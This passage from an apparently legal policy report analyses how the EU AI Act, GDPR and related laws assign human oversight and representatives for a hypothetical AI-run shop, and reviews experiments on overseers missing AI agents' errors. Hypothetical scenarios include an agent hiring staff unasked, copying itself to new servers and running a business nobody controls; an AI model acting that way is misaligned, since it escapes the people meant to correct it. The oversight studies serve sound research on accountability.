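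The provider itself decides whether an exemption applies, but must document its reasoning and register the system in the EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing this registration, but Parliament and the Council kept it in the Digital Omnibus. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules, it can order corrections and fine the provider. The registration covers the product, so an entry for a shift-planning tool would not show that Tidewell used it or who was in charge there.

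### An agent sold for every purpose

The software firm may declare no high-risk purpose for Tidewell's agent and simply advertise an assistant that "runs your business". As explained earlier, the Commission would treat such a system as high-risk unless the provider consistently excluded high-risk uses. DLA Piper (2026) observes that many providers of general-purpose AI mention recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing, so this could affect many agents.

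Article 26 applies to deployers of high-risk systems, and a do-everything agent could be a high-risk system even at a company that uses it only to order kettles. On a literal reading, Tidewell would then need a human overseer after all. The Commission's comments on credit scoring suggest that the duty covers only the high-risk purpose, and a court might well find it absurd to require oversight of hiring at a shop that hires nobody. Still, this is the closest the Act comes to a general accountable-human mandate, though the effect is accidental. A provider can also prevent it by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all its materials.

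Suppose the provider does exclude them, and Tidewell uses the agent to hire people anyway. Article 25 makes a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

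Tidewell would fall under the last of these by turning a shop assistant into a recruiter. It would then have to build in human oversight under Article 14, write technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment, none of which a company without staff can easily do. Article 25 normally obliges the original provider to help, unless that provider clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. The shop therefore carries a heavier burden when the software firm has been careful to exclude such uses. If the firm had openly sold the agent for recruitment, Tidewell would have remained a deployer.

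The case is harder when nobody at Tidewell decides to use the agent for hiring. Told to make a profit before Christmas, the agent finds a job site, places an advertisement and ranks the replies. Article 25 applies to a person or company that modifies the intended purpose, and it is not obvious that Tidewell has modified anything. Bristows discuss a related problem, in which agents discover ways to use their tools after deployment that the provider neither designed nor expected. They warn that without a replayable record of the agent's tools, memory and permissions, it may be impossible to measure whether the agent has changed substantially.

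Tidewell is probably responsible, because it gave the agent an open-ended goal and the access needed to pursue it. Otherwise a company could avoid Article 25 by giving vague instructions. But the article's wording does not settle this, and the European Commission has said it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### Selling on credit

If Tidewell lets customers pay for a washing machine over twelve months and has its agent decide who can be trusted to pay, point 5(b) of Annex III becomes relevant. It covers AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of natural persons or establishes their credit score. The European Commission, which links this category to access to financial resources and essential services, includes ordinary loans and credit but excludes premium credit cards and special loans for leisure or travel. Instalments on a washing machine look more like ordinary credit, and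 in any case a provider that wants to stay outside the category must show that its system is intended solely for non-essential services.

Some related tasks fall outside the Act's high-risk category. The agent may check for stolen cards or forged documents, because the Act exempts the detection of financial fraud, and it may send personalised offers. It may also assess whether a hotel company will pay for forty kettles, provided it examines the company's accounts and not an individual's finances.

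As the deployer of a credit-scoring system, Tidewell must assign a human overseer and carry out the fundamental rights assessment described earlier. This is the only version of the shop in which an authority would routinely hear about oversight.

Tidewell could reduce these duties by buying scores from a credit agency. The agency would then be the deployer of the scoring system, and the overseer would work there. But if Tidewell's agent combined the score with a customer's past orders, the agent would probably be evaluating creditworthiness itself.

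### The right to a human decision under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018 and does not depend on the AI Act's risk tiers. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 among the rules that apply to recruitment agents. Refusing credit or dismissing a worker would also normally count as such a decision, but choosing a brand of kettle would not, because it is not a decision about a person.

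The right has three exceptions. A company may rely on a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. So if Tidewell's agent refuses a customer credit under either of these exceptions, someone at Tidewell must be able to review the case when she asks.

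Courts have interpreted the article fairly strictly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Tidewell and its credit agency therefore cannot each avoid the article by saying the other made the decision. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate some drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. The same reasoning would apply to an owner who approves every dismissal without reading it.

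Article 22 of the GDPR requires a human at more businesses than Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do, and it already applies. But the company doesn't have to involve a human until somebody objects to a decision, and it can choose anyone with the power to change that decision. No one has to oversee the business in the meantime. The article may also become weaker. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. In July 2026, the law firm Paul, Weiss said the GDPR changes were still going through a separate legislative process.

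### Decisions that only a human may take

Unlike the AI Act, the Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's contract or account, or any other decision that harms the worker to the same degree. One of the European Commission's examples of a high-risk system is one that automatically suspends online tutors whose ratings stay low. The AI Act allows this system if the platform complies with the high-risk duties, but the directive requires a human to make the decision to suspend.

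The directive also requires platforms to have enough people to oversee the effects of automated decisions. These people must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or punish them for doing this work. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act lack this protection. Workers also have a right to discuss a decision with a contact person and to have it reviewed. All of these rules could be used in an accountable-human mandate with little change.

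However, the directive covers only digital labour platforms. These are businesses that provide a service at a customer's request, at least partly by electronic means, organise individuals' paid work as an essential part of that service, and use automated monitoring or decision-making. A shop selling kettles from its own warehouse is not a digital labour platform, but Tidewell might become one if its agent started sending self-employed fitters to install dishwashers in customers' homes.

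Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company, so a fitter in a country that missed the deadline could not enforce the rule directly against Tidewell.

Some critics of the AI Act want more laws like the directive. Yusifli, a doctoral researcher, argues that the Act's product-safety approach does not adequately address the imbalance of power between employers and workers, and recommends additional laws for particular sectors. The argument is convincing for workers in an AI-run business, but suppliers and ordinary customers would need other laws, and a mandate built sector by sector would leave gaps between those laws.

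### A shop run from outside the EU

Suppose the owner moves the company to Singapore and continues to sell to customers in Portugal. The Singaporean company is now the deployer, and under Article 2(1)(c) the Act still applies to it and the software firm if the agent's output is used in the EU. The agent's replies to Portuguese customers clearly qualify, so the disclosure duty in Article 50 still applies to its provider.

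The test is where the AI system's output is used, not where the goods go. If the agent ranks applicants for a warehouse job in Singapore, the ranking is used there, and the Act's hiring rules probably do not apply, even if the worker packs only parcels for Lisbon. The rules do apply if the agent selects a courier in Lisbon. A recital in the Act refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, which would protect a foreign shop whose agent's text reached Europe by chance.

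On paper, then, moving abroad changes little for hiring in Europe or for credit to European customers. The company must still assign a human overseer, though that person may also live in Singapore. The GDPR also applies to foreign companies that offer goods to people in the EU, so a customer in Porto keeps her right to human intervention when the agent refuses her credit. The Act makes foreign providers of high-risk systems appoint a representative in the EU, but it does not require this of foreign deployers.

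### Nobody behind the software

In the last version there is no company. The agent runs on rented servers, pays for them in cryptocurrency and sells digital goods, such as patterns for 3D printers. A deployer must be a natural or legal person, a public authority, an agency or another body. An AI system is none of these, so it cannot be its own deployer. If no such person or body uses the agent under their authority, it has no deployer, and the duties in Article 26 apply to no one.

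Usually, though, somebody started it. That person is probably both the agent's provider and its deployer, because she put it into service for her own use. The exemption for personal, non-professional activity would not help her, because she launched a business. She might argue that she no longer has authority over the agent because she has thrown away the passwords. But the Commission's reading of "authority", described earlier, does not require technical control, and it would be strange to free people from their duties because they had made their software impossible to stop.

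The argument gets weaker if she has died, or if the agent copied itself to a new server and nobody decided to deploy the copy. The authorities could then look for the provider, but someone who published the code as a hobby may not count as a provider, because placing a system on the market requires commercial activity. The Act also exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under the prohibitions or Article 50. A shop agent that talks to customers falls under Article 50, so a firm that released it commercially would still have the disclosure duty.

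AI-run shops with nobody behind them will probably be rare. More often there will be a person the authorities cannot identify, and better definitions of "provider" and "deployer" would not help them find that person.

The table sets out the result for each version. The duties in the fourth column start in December 2027.

| What the agent does | Deployer | Articles 4 and 50 | Human oversight under Articles 14 and 26 | Human required by other EU law |
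|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders stock, sets prices, answers customers | The company | Yes; disclosure falls mainly on the agent's provider | No, unless the provider also sells the agent for high-risk uses | Only for significant automated decisions about individuals |
| Hires, schedules and dismisses staff | The company | Yes | Yes, for staffing only, with narrow exemptions | Often on request under the GDPR; for suspensions and dismissals if the company is a labour platform |
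| Scores customers' credit | The company, or the credit agency if the company buys its scores | Yes | Yes, for credit only | Often on request under the GDPR |
| Does any of this from outside the EU | The foreign company | Yes, where the output is used in the EU | Yes, for high-risk output used in the EU | Under the GDPR, if it offers goods to people in the EU |
| Runs a shop with no company or person behind it | None | Only on a provider, if there is one | Nobody to appoint the overseer | Nobody to provide the human |

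## Authorised representatives: the legal text and the record of similar duties

Suppose the authorities in Lisbon want to know how Tidewell's hiring agent ranks applicants, and the firm that built the agent is in California. They can write to the firm, but they can't search its office or compel anyone there to answer. The AI Act addresses this through the authorised representative, a person or company in the EU that a foreign provider appoints in writing to deal with authorities on its behalf. *Recital 82*, a passage of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that someone established in the EU should be able, "under all circumstances", to give authorities the information they need about a system's compliance.

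Other EU laws have long required websites, online platforms and makers of medical devices to appoint such representatives, so there is some evidence of how well the requirement works against businesses based abroad.

### The duties in Articles 22 and 54

Article 22 covers providers of high-risk AI systems based outside the EU and takes effect with the other high-risk duties. Before making a system available on the EU market, the provider must appoint a representative by written mandate and enable it to carry out the tasks in the mandate. Under the definition quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 22*, the representative must have "received and accepted" the mandate, so a provider can't appoint one without its agreement.

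According to the European Commission's *Article 22*, the mandate must empower the representative to:

- check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and the declaration of conformity (its formal statement that the system meets the Act's requirements), and has carried out an appropriate conformity assessment;
- keep these documents, any certificate and the provider's contact details available to authorities for 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service;
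- give an authority, on a reasoned request, whatever else it needs to judge compliance, including the system's logs if the provider controls them;
- cooperate in any action the authority takes on the system, particularly to reduce its risks;
- register the system in the EU database where the Act requires it or, if the provider does so itself, check that the entry gives the representative's own name and contact details correctly.

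Authorities may address the representative "in addition to or instead of the provider" on any compliance matter. A Portuguese authority, for example, can send its questions to a representative's office in Dublin without having to find the right contact at a provider in California.

If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the market surveillance authority why. A provider that goes on selling without a representative commits a further breach, so a resignation puts some pressure on the provider. However, the representative loses a paying client by reporting the provider, and will learn of most problems only from documents the provider supplies. Article 22 also doesn't specify who keeps the documents after a resignation, although a separate article requires member states to plan for the bankruptcy of either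 party.

Article 54 sets similar duties for foreign developers of general-purpose AI models and already applies. Its text (in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*) makes the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, the main authority. The representative must check more than under Article 22, because it must verify that the developer has met all its obligations as a model provider, including the safety duties for models with systemic risk. It must also cooperate when authorities act on a model that another company has built into its own product, such as a shop agent.

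Developers of free and open-source models don't need a representative if they publish the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and information on its architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. So if Tidewell's software firm built its agent on a small open model from abroad, there might be nobody in the EU to answer for that model.

### A contact without control

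The representative may be a company, so the appointment need not identify a human. Stephenson Harwood's *The Role of the Authorised Representative under the EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, suggests appointing the provider's own EU subsidiary or a professional firm that sells the service. It acknowledges that the tasks can look like "mailbox" requirements, but argues that the duty to end the mandate makes the role serious. It also advises the two sides to agree liability caps and indemnities, which could leave the representative with little to lose.

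The representative's name is easy to find, unlike that of a deployer's overseer, because the provider must include it in the instructions for use, the declaration of conformity and the database registration.

The representative does not need to be able to control or stop the AI system, because all its tasks concern documents, information and cooperation. If the authorities ordered the Californian firm to withdraw its hiring agent, the representative could pass on the order and resign if the firm ignored it. Articles 22 and 54 also set no minimum for a representative's staff, expertise or capital.

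The biggest gap for AI-run businesses is that foreign deployers don't need an authorised representative, as Tidewell's move to Singapore showed. If the agent only orders stock and sets prices, its provider doesn't need one either.

A company that builds its own agent may avoid the duty to appoint a representative too. Article 22 requires the appointment before a provider makes a system "available on the Union market", which the Act defines as supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of business. A Singaporean company that runs its own hiring agent on its own servers does not supply it to anyone. If the agent ranked applicants in Lisbon, the company would still be a provider with duties under the Act, but on this wording it might not need a representative. A court could decide otherwise, since the gap defeats the purpose stated in recital 82.

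### The liability clause that lawmakers dropped

An earlier draft, the Council's position of December 2022, contained two stricter rules that are not in the final Act. The first would have made the representative liable for defective AI systems jointly with the provider, under the EU's product liability directive, so an injured person could have claimed the full amount from either. The second would have required the representative, when the provider registered a system itself, to check eleven items in the entry, not just its own contact details.

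The Act's preamble doesn't explain the change. The most likely reason is that lawmakers wanted to avoid duplicating a new product liability directive, which they were also negotiating during 2023. That directive makes a foreign manufacturer's EU representative liable for defective products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If so, lawmakers moved the liability to another law rather than rejecting the idea. But the directive covers injury and damage to property or data, so it wouldn't help an applicant whom a hiring agent had unfairly rejected, or a supplier whom Tidewell had failed to pay.

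### How other EU laws design the role

Three other laws show what the AI Act could have required.

| Law | Who must appoint a representative | What the representative answers for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 22 and 54 | Foreign providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models | Its own tasks |
| GDPR, Article 27 | Foreign organisations that handle personal data to offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor them, including contractors | Its own record-keeping and replies to authorities |
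| Digital Services Act, Article 13 | Foreign online intermediaries, such as social networks and marketplaces, that serve the EU | The intermediary's breaches of the Act |
| Medical Devices Regulation, Article 11 | Foreign manufacturers of medical devices | Its own tasks, and defective devices if the manufacturer has neglected its duties |

The GDPR's duty applies most widely because it depends on what a company does with data, not on whether it supplies a product. A shop in Singapore that regularly sells to people in Portugal handles their names and addresses, so it will normally need a representative, whether a person or an AI runs it. The exemption for occasional, low-risk processing does not cover regular sales. Both customers and authorities have the right to take matters to the representative, as the law firm Bird & Bird explains. Under the AI Act, only authorities have that right.

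The Digital Services Act covers fewer businesses but requires more of the representative. It applies to intermediaries, which would include an AI-run marketplace for other people's kettles but not a shop that sells its own. An intermediary must give its representative enough powers and resources to cooperate with authorities and comply with their decisions, and must publish the representative's name, address and telephone number. Authorities can hold the representative liable when the intermediary breaks the law.

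If a medical device manufacturer fails to meet its legal obligations, its authorised representative is jointly liable with it. A patient with a faulty implant can then sue a company in Europe for the whole loss. The Council's abandoned clause for AI used almost the same words, but did not require the provider to have neglected its duties first. The device representative must also have at least one qualified expert in the rules permanently available, so the arrangement includes a competent human.

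Liability probably changes how representatives choose their clients. A firm that might have to pay for an AI-run company's breaches has good reason to find out who owns the company, demand a deposit or insurance, and turn away anyone who won't give a name. That would be a useful identity check at no cost to the authorities. This check works only if the representative has money of its own, since a shell company has little to lose by accepting unlimited liability.

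### Rondon v LexisNexis: no liability unless the law provides for it

The GDPR left some doubt about whether a claimant could make a representative pay for a foreign company's breaches. Its recital 80 says a representative should be "subject to enforcement proceedings" if the foreign company does not comply. Baldo Sansó Rondón tried to use this in England. He objected to his profile in a database that an American company, World Compliance Inc, published and maintained. He sued the company's representative, LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK, as 5 Essex Chambers' *Article 27 representatives are not liable for the acts of controllers* recounts.

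The High Court dismissed the claim on 28 May 2021. According to Wiggin's *High Court rules that the EU representative of a foreign data controller*, Mrs Justice Collins Rice reasoned that if lawmakers had wanted representatives to be liable, they would have said so more clearly in the articles themselves. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that she also saw a practical problem, because a representative standing in for the foreign company would have to be able to provide what the claimant wants, and it may have no such power over that company's database.

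The judge described the representative's role as "considerably fuller" than that of "a mere postbox", in a passage quoted in EDPO's *England and Wales High Court rules that the GDPR Art. 27 Representative*. EDPO sells representative services and has an interest in both parts of the ruling, but the quoted words are the judge's.

The ruling doesn't bind courts in the EU, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, also says in its guidelines that a representative does not become liable in the foreign company's place. A court would probably reach the same result under the AI Act, and more easily, because Recital 82 doesn't mention enforcement proceedings against representatives and lawmakers removed an express liability clause during drafting. Authorities can fine an AI Act representative, as Friedl points out in a commentary for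 the law firm Taylor Wessing, but the Act does not make the representative liable for the provider's breaches.

### Companies that never appointed anyone

Locatefamily.com publishes people's names, addresses and telephone numbers, often without their knowledge, supposedly to help users find lost relatives. WSGR Data Advisor's *Locatefamily.com Fined EUR 525,000 for Failure to Appoint an EU Representative* (2021) reports that the Dutch data protection authority announced a €525,000 fine on 12 May 2021 because the site had no EU representative. The authority threatened a further €20,000 for every two weeks without one, up to €120,000. The site would reach that maximum after twelve weeks, and further delay would then add no penalty under the order. The Herefordshire & Worcestershire Chamber of Commerce's *Dutch DPA imposes fine of €525,000 on Locatefamily.com* (2021) reports no sign of a representative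 the day after the announcement, though that is too soon to prove much.

The Chamber called the company American, while Doyle Clayton's *Failure to appoint an EU representative results in €525,000 fine* described its location as unclear. An authority is unlikely to collect half a million euros from a website whose country it can't establish.

Clearview AI is easier to find. The New York company has collected tens of billions of face photographs from the internet so that its customers, mainly police and government agencies, can identify a person from a picture. The Austrian authority ordered it on 10 May 2023 to name a representative, according to the EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023), but the company did not do so. On 16 May 2024 the Dutch authority fined Clearview €30.5 million, mainly for using biometric data without a legal basis. The EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory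 Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* lists the missing representative as a separate violation.

The Dutch authority announced the fine that September and threatened up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued. Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* notes that Clearview had not objected to the decision and so could no longer appeal. According to Tech Monitor, the company told journalists that the decision was "unenforceable".

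The Austrian privacy group noyb puts Clearview's fines from the French, Greek, Italian and Dutch authorities at roughly €100 million and complains that the company ignores them. France fined it again in May 2023 for not paying the original €20 million, Fortune (2024) reports. The Czech journalist Vlačihová writes in *60 miliard tváří* that Clearview still has no EU representative, which makes it harder for regulators to communicate with it and serve documents, and that the Greek authority's decision never reached the company. A representative would have solved the problem of serving documents, but would not have made Clearview pay.

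In Britain, the difficulty has instead been settling whether the law applies to a foreign company like Clearview. Clearview fought the £7.5 million fine that the UK's Information Commissioner imposed in May 2022, and a first tribunal found that its activities fell outside UK data protection law. In October 2025 a higher tribunal mostly sided with the Commissioner and sent the case back for a decision on the fine, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview then got permission to appeal again. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, gives the hearing dates as 19 to 21 October 2026, more than four years after the fine.

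### Going after the managers

When fines on the company failed, regulators and campaigners turned to the people who run it. Aleid Wolfsen, the Dutch authority's chairman, said in 2024 that it would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's directors personally. In the statement that Tech Monitor quotes, he said directors are liable if they know of the violations, have the authority to stop them and fail to do so. The authority does not appear to have fined any of them since.

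On 28 October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Austria punishes some data protection breaches as crimes, and noyb argues that criminal procedure gives prosecutors EU-wide tools that data protection authorities lack. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that executives could face jail. The threat of jail matters mostly if they travel to Europe, but executives may well take being unable to travel there more seriously than the company takes another unpaid fine.

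Wolfsen's test would be hard to apply to an AI-run business. Clearview's managers know what their company does. The Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) describes the Dutch authority's concern that the company knowingly carried on after other regulators had penalised it. Tidewell's owner, by contrast, stopped paying attention on the first day. She has the authority to stop her agent, but she could truthfully deny knowing that it had broken any law. A personal duty that depends on knowledge therefore gives owners a reason not to monitor their agents, unless the law also requires them to.

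### Letterbox representatives and South Korea's response

Even when a foreign company appoints someone, the appointment may achieve little. Since December 2024, nearly every consumer product sold in the EU, including those foreign sellers post directly to customers, has needed a responsible company or person in the EU whose name and address appear on the product, its packaging or its documents. An importer, a hired representative or, in some cases, the warehouse that ships the parcels can fill the role. The law does not limit how many sellers one address may serve. A firm representing thousands of them could hardly know much about any one product, although the role includes some product checks.

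South Korea has had a similar duty in data protection for longer, and its lawmakers have had to tighten it. Large foreign companies must appoint a domestic agent to handle privacy complaints and supply documents to the regulator. Critics complained that companies with sizeable Korean subsidiaries were appointing small outside firms, some with little more than an address. Since October 2025, a foreign company with a Korean subsidiary has had to appoint that subsidiary as its agent and supervise its work. This is a sensible fix for multinationals, because the subsidiary has staff and assets and can contact head office directly, but it doesn't address businesses that have no subsidiary.

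Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, extends the idea to foreign AI companies. Their domestic agent reports on safety measures and helps with the duties for "high-impact" AI, roughly the EU's "high-risk" category. If the agent breaks these rules, the law treats the foreign company as having broken them. But the duty to have an agent applies only to large companies, such as those with a million daily users in Korea or annual revenue of a trillion won (roughly €600 million), so a small AI-run shop would be exempt. The maximum fine for having no agent is 30 million won (less than €20,000), which is negligible for a company that large, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

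### What to expect from an AI-run business abroad

The Singaporean version of Tidewell sells kettles to Portugal with an agent that handles only stock, prices and customer questions. It needs no representative under the AI Act, but it does need one under the GDPR, and product safety law requires it to have a responsible company for its kettles. Each could be a hired firm that has never met the owner and cannot stop the agent.

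The agent might make these appointments itself by filling in a form on a representative's website and paying the annual fee. Article 22 requires the representative to keep the provider's contact details, which could be an email address that the agent reads, but not to identify who controls the provider. An authority that followed the chain from the representative to the company could end up at another piece of software.

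Most businesses with something to lose in Europe, such as a warehouse, a bank account or the chance to attract investors, will appoint a representative and answer its letters. The cases of Clearview and Locatefamily.com probably make the duty look less effective than it is, because companies that comply don't make the news. But they are a good guide to how businesses with no assets in the EU would behave, such as an AI-run shop selling digital patterns from rented servers.

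Such a shop would be more exposed than Clearview in one respect, because it needs European customers to pay it, whereas Clearview told the Dutch authority that it served only agencies outside the EU. Authorities can put pressure on the payment companies, marketplaces and couriers between the shop and its customers. They can also warn local customers off, as Wolfsen did when he told Dutch organisations that using Clearview was illegal. But the shop would be harder to deal with in other respects. Its owner could close a fined company and have the agent open another under a new name within days, long before any authority had finished its first investigation.

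A stricter representative duty would help with part of this. If it covered foreign deployers as the GDPR covers foreign users of data, and made the representative liable as the Digital Services Act does, reputable firms would hesitate to act for a company whose owner they couldn't identify. If the law also treated notices sent to the representative as received by the owner, she would find it harder to plead ignorance. But the owners most likely to ignore European law would not appoint a representative, and stopping them would still depend on the payment companies and others that do business with them in Europe.

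## Experiments on whether human overseers catch AI errors

Articles 14 and 26 assume that a competent person with the authority to overrule an AI system will notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption on recruiters, bankers, doctors, programmers and paid online workers. An overseer can fail by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a correct one. Someone who rejected everything would catch every error but also reject every correct output, so a fair test has to measure both kinds of failure, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues.

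### Recruiters and lenders with a biased AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment closest to the Act's high-risk uses. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in the summer of 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals earned more if the person they picked had done well.

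About a third of them decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI, which discriminated, as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, while those using the fair AI showed no gender preference and those using the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led participants to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove participants' existing nationality bias.

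Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust AI advice, rather than automation bias. Participants often overrode the AI, partly to suit their own preferences, but its bias still affected the outcome. In this case, a regulator who took a log full of overrides as proof of healthy oversight would have been mistaken.

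In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's EU Policy Lab, in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends such guidance, along with training and continuous monitoring of outcomes.

The experiment was artificial in some respects. Participants knew only six facts about each applicant and never learned whether they had chosen well. Bias is also hard to spot one pair at a time, so an overseer who reviews a month's totals might do better than one who approves individual decisions.

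### Accepting wrong advice

Doubts about human oversight predate the AI Act. In 2022 the American scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people could not provide the oversight the policies expected, and that the policies made flawed algorithms look safer than they were. He wanted agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to produce evidence that oversight would work.

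In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was largest in decision-making tasks, and the combination did best where people had outperformed the AI. As AI systems improve, an overseer may therefore lower the average quality of decisions. She could still be worth having if she prevents a few disasters, which an average doesn't show.

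Most of these experiments predate today's AI agents. Researchers have since used language models and agents, and looked more closely at which errors people miss.

The largest effects come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The simulated system gave ten correct suggestions to build trust, then got 12 of the next 40 wrong, a far higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate.

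NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who already knew about AI's weaknesses, having completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Those who received answers with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct ones. The trial can't show how much the training helped, because every participant had taken it, but it did not fully protect them from AI errors.

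In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 2,784 people recruited online in the United States. Participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and had to say whether the figure was correct. They caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors in how the AI had applied the definitions, even though those definitions were on the screen. An overseer like these participants would probably notice that a shop's AI agent had ordered 400 kettles instead of 40, but not that it had misapplied a rule on notice periods.

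*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found lower rates when it compared participants from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants first gave their own answer in an identification task, then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. They switched to a wrong recommendation at a rate of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. Committing to an answer first may have protected them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert assessment, concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the overseer's accountability. The link to accountability gives some hope that requiring an accountable human would reduce the bias.

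### Checking an agent's work

Someone who oversees an agent often judges finished work that took the agent dozens of steps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. They ran three studies with 12 people each, and the participants in at least the first and last were employees of a large technology firm.

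In the first study, participants worked alongside the agent. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. In the second study, people judged finished answers using three different summaries. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a summary built around citations, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked sensible.

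For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into a new interface with links to the evidence. Participants who found an error did so in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but participants' accuracy hardly improved. Those who wrongly accepted an answer were also more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 in the old interface. The samples are too small for precise estimates, but the results give providers a reason not to rely on a better dashboard to satisfy Article 14 without testing whether it works.

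*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. Each participant completed six programming tasks. In two the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check despite containing an error. The instructions warned that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

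The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the compulsory check, but many reran an example that could not reveal the error or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence that revealed an error but misread it.

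Programmers who were more skilled at the underlying task resolved more of the silent errors. Beginners resolved 17% and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If these results hold in other fields, the "necessary competence" in Article 26 should mean knowing the field, such as hiring or credit, as well as the software.

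Alertness also seemed to fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. They also note that detection rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, and that short exercises with planted errors differ from real software development.

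That last limitation affects the whole field. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) observe in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks. A real overseer knows her business and can call a supplier about an odd invoice, but she also has other work to do and no researcher watching her.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so people must supervise the work as it happens. If so, that counts against the retrospective review in the draft standard.

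### The duty to "remain aware" of automation bias

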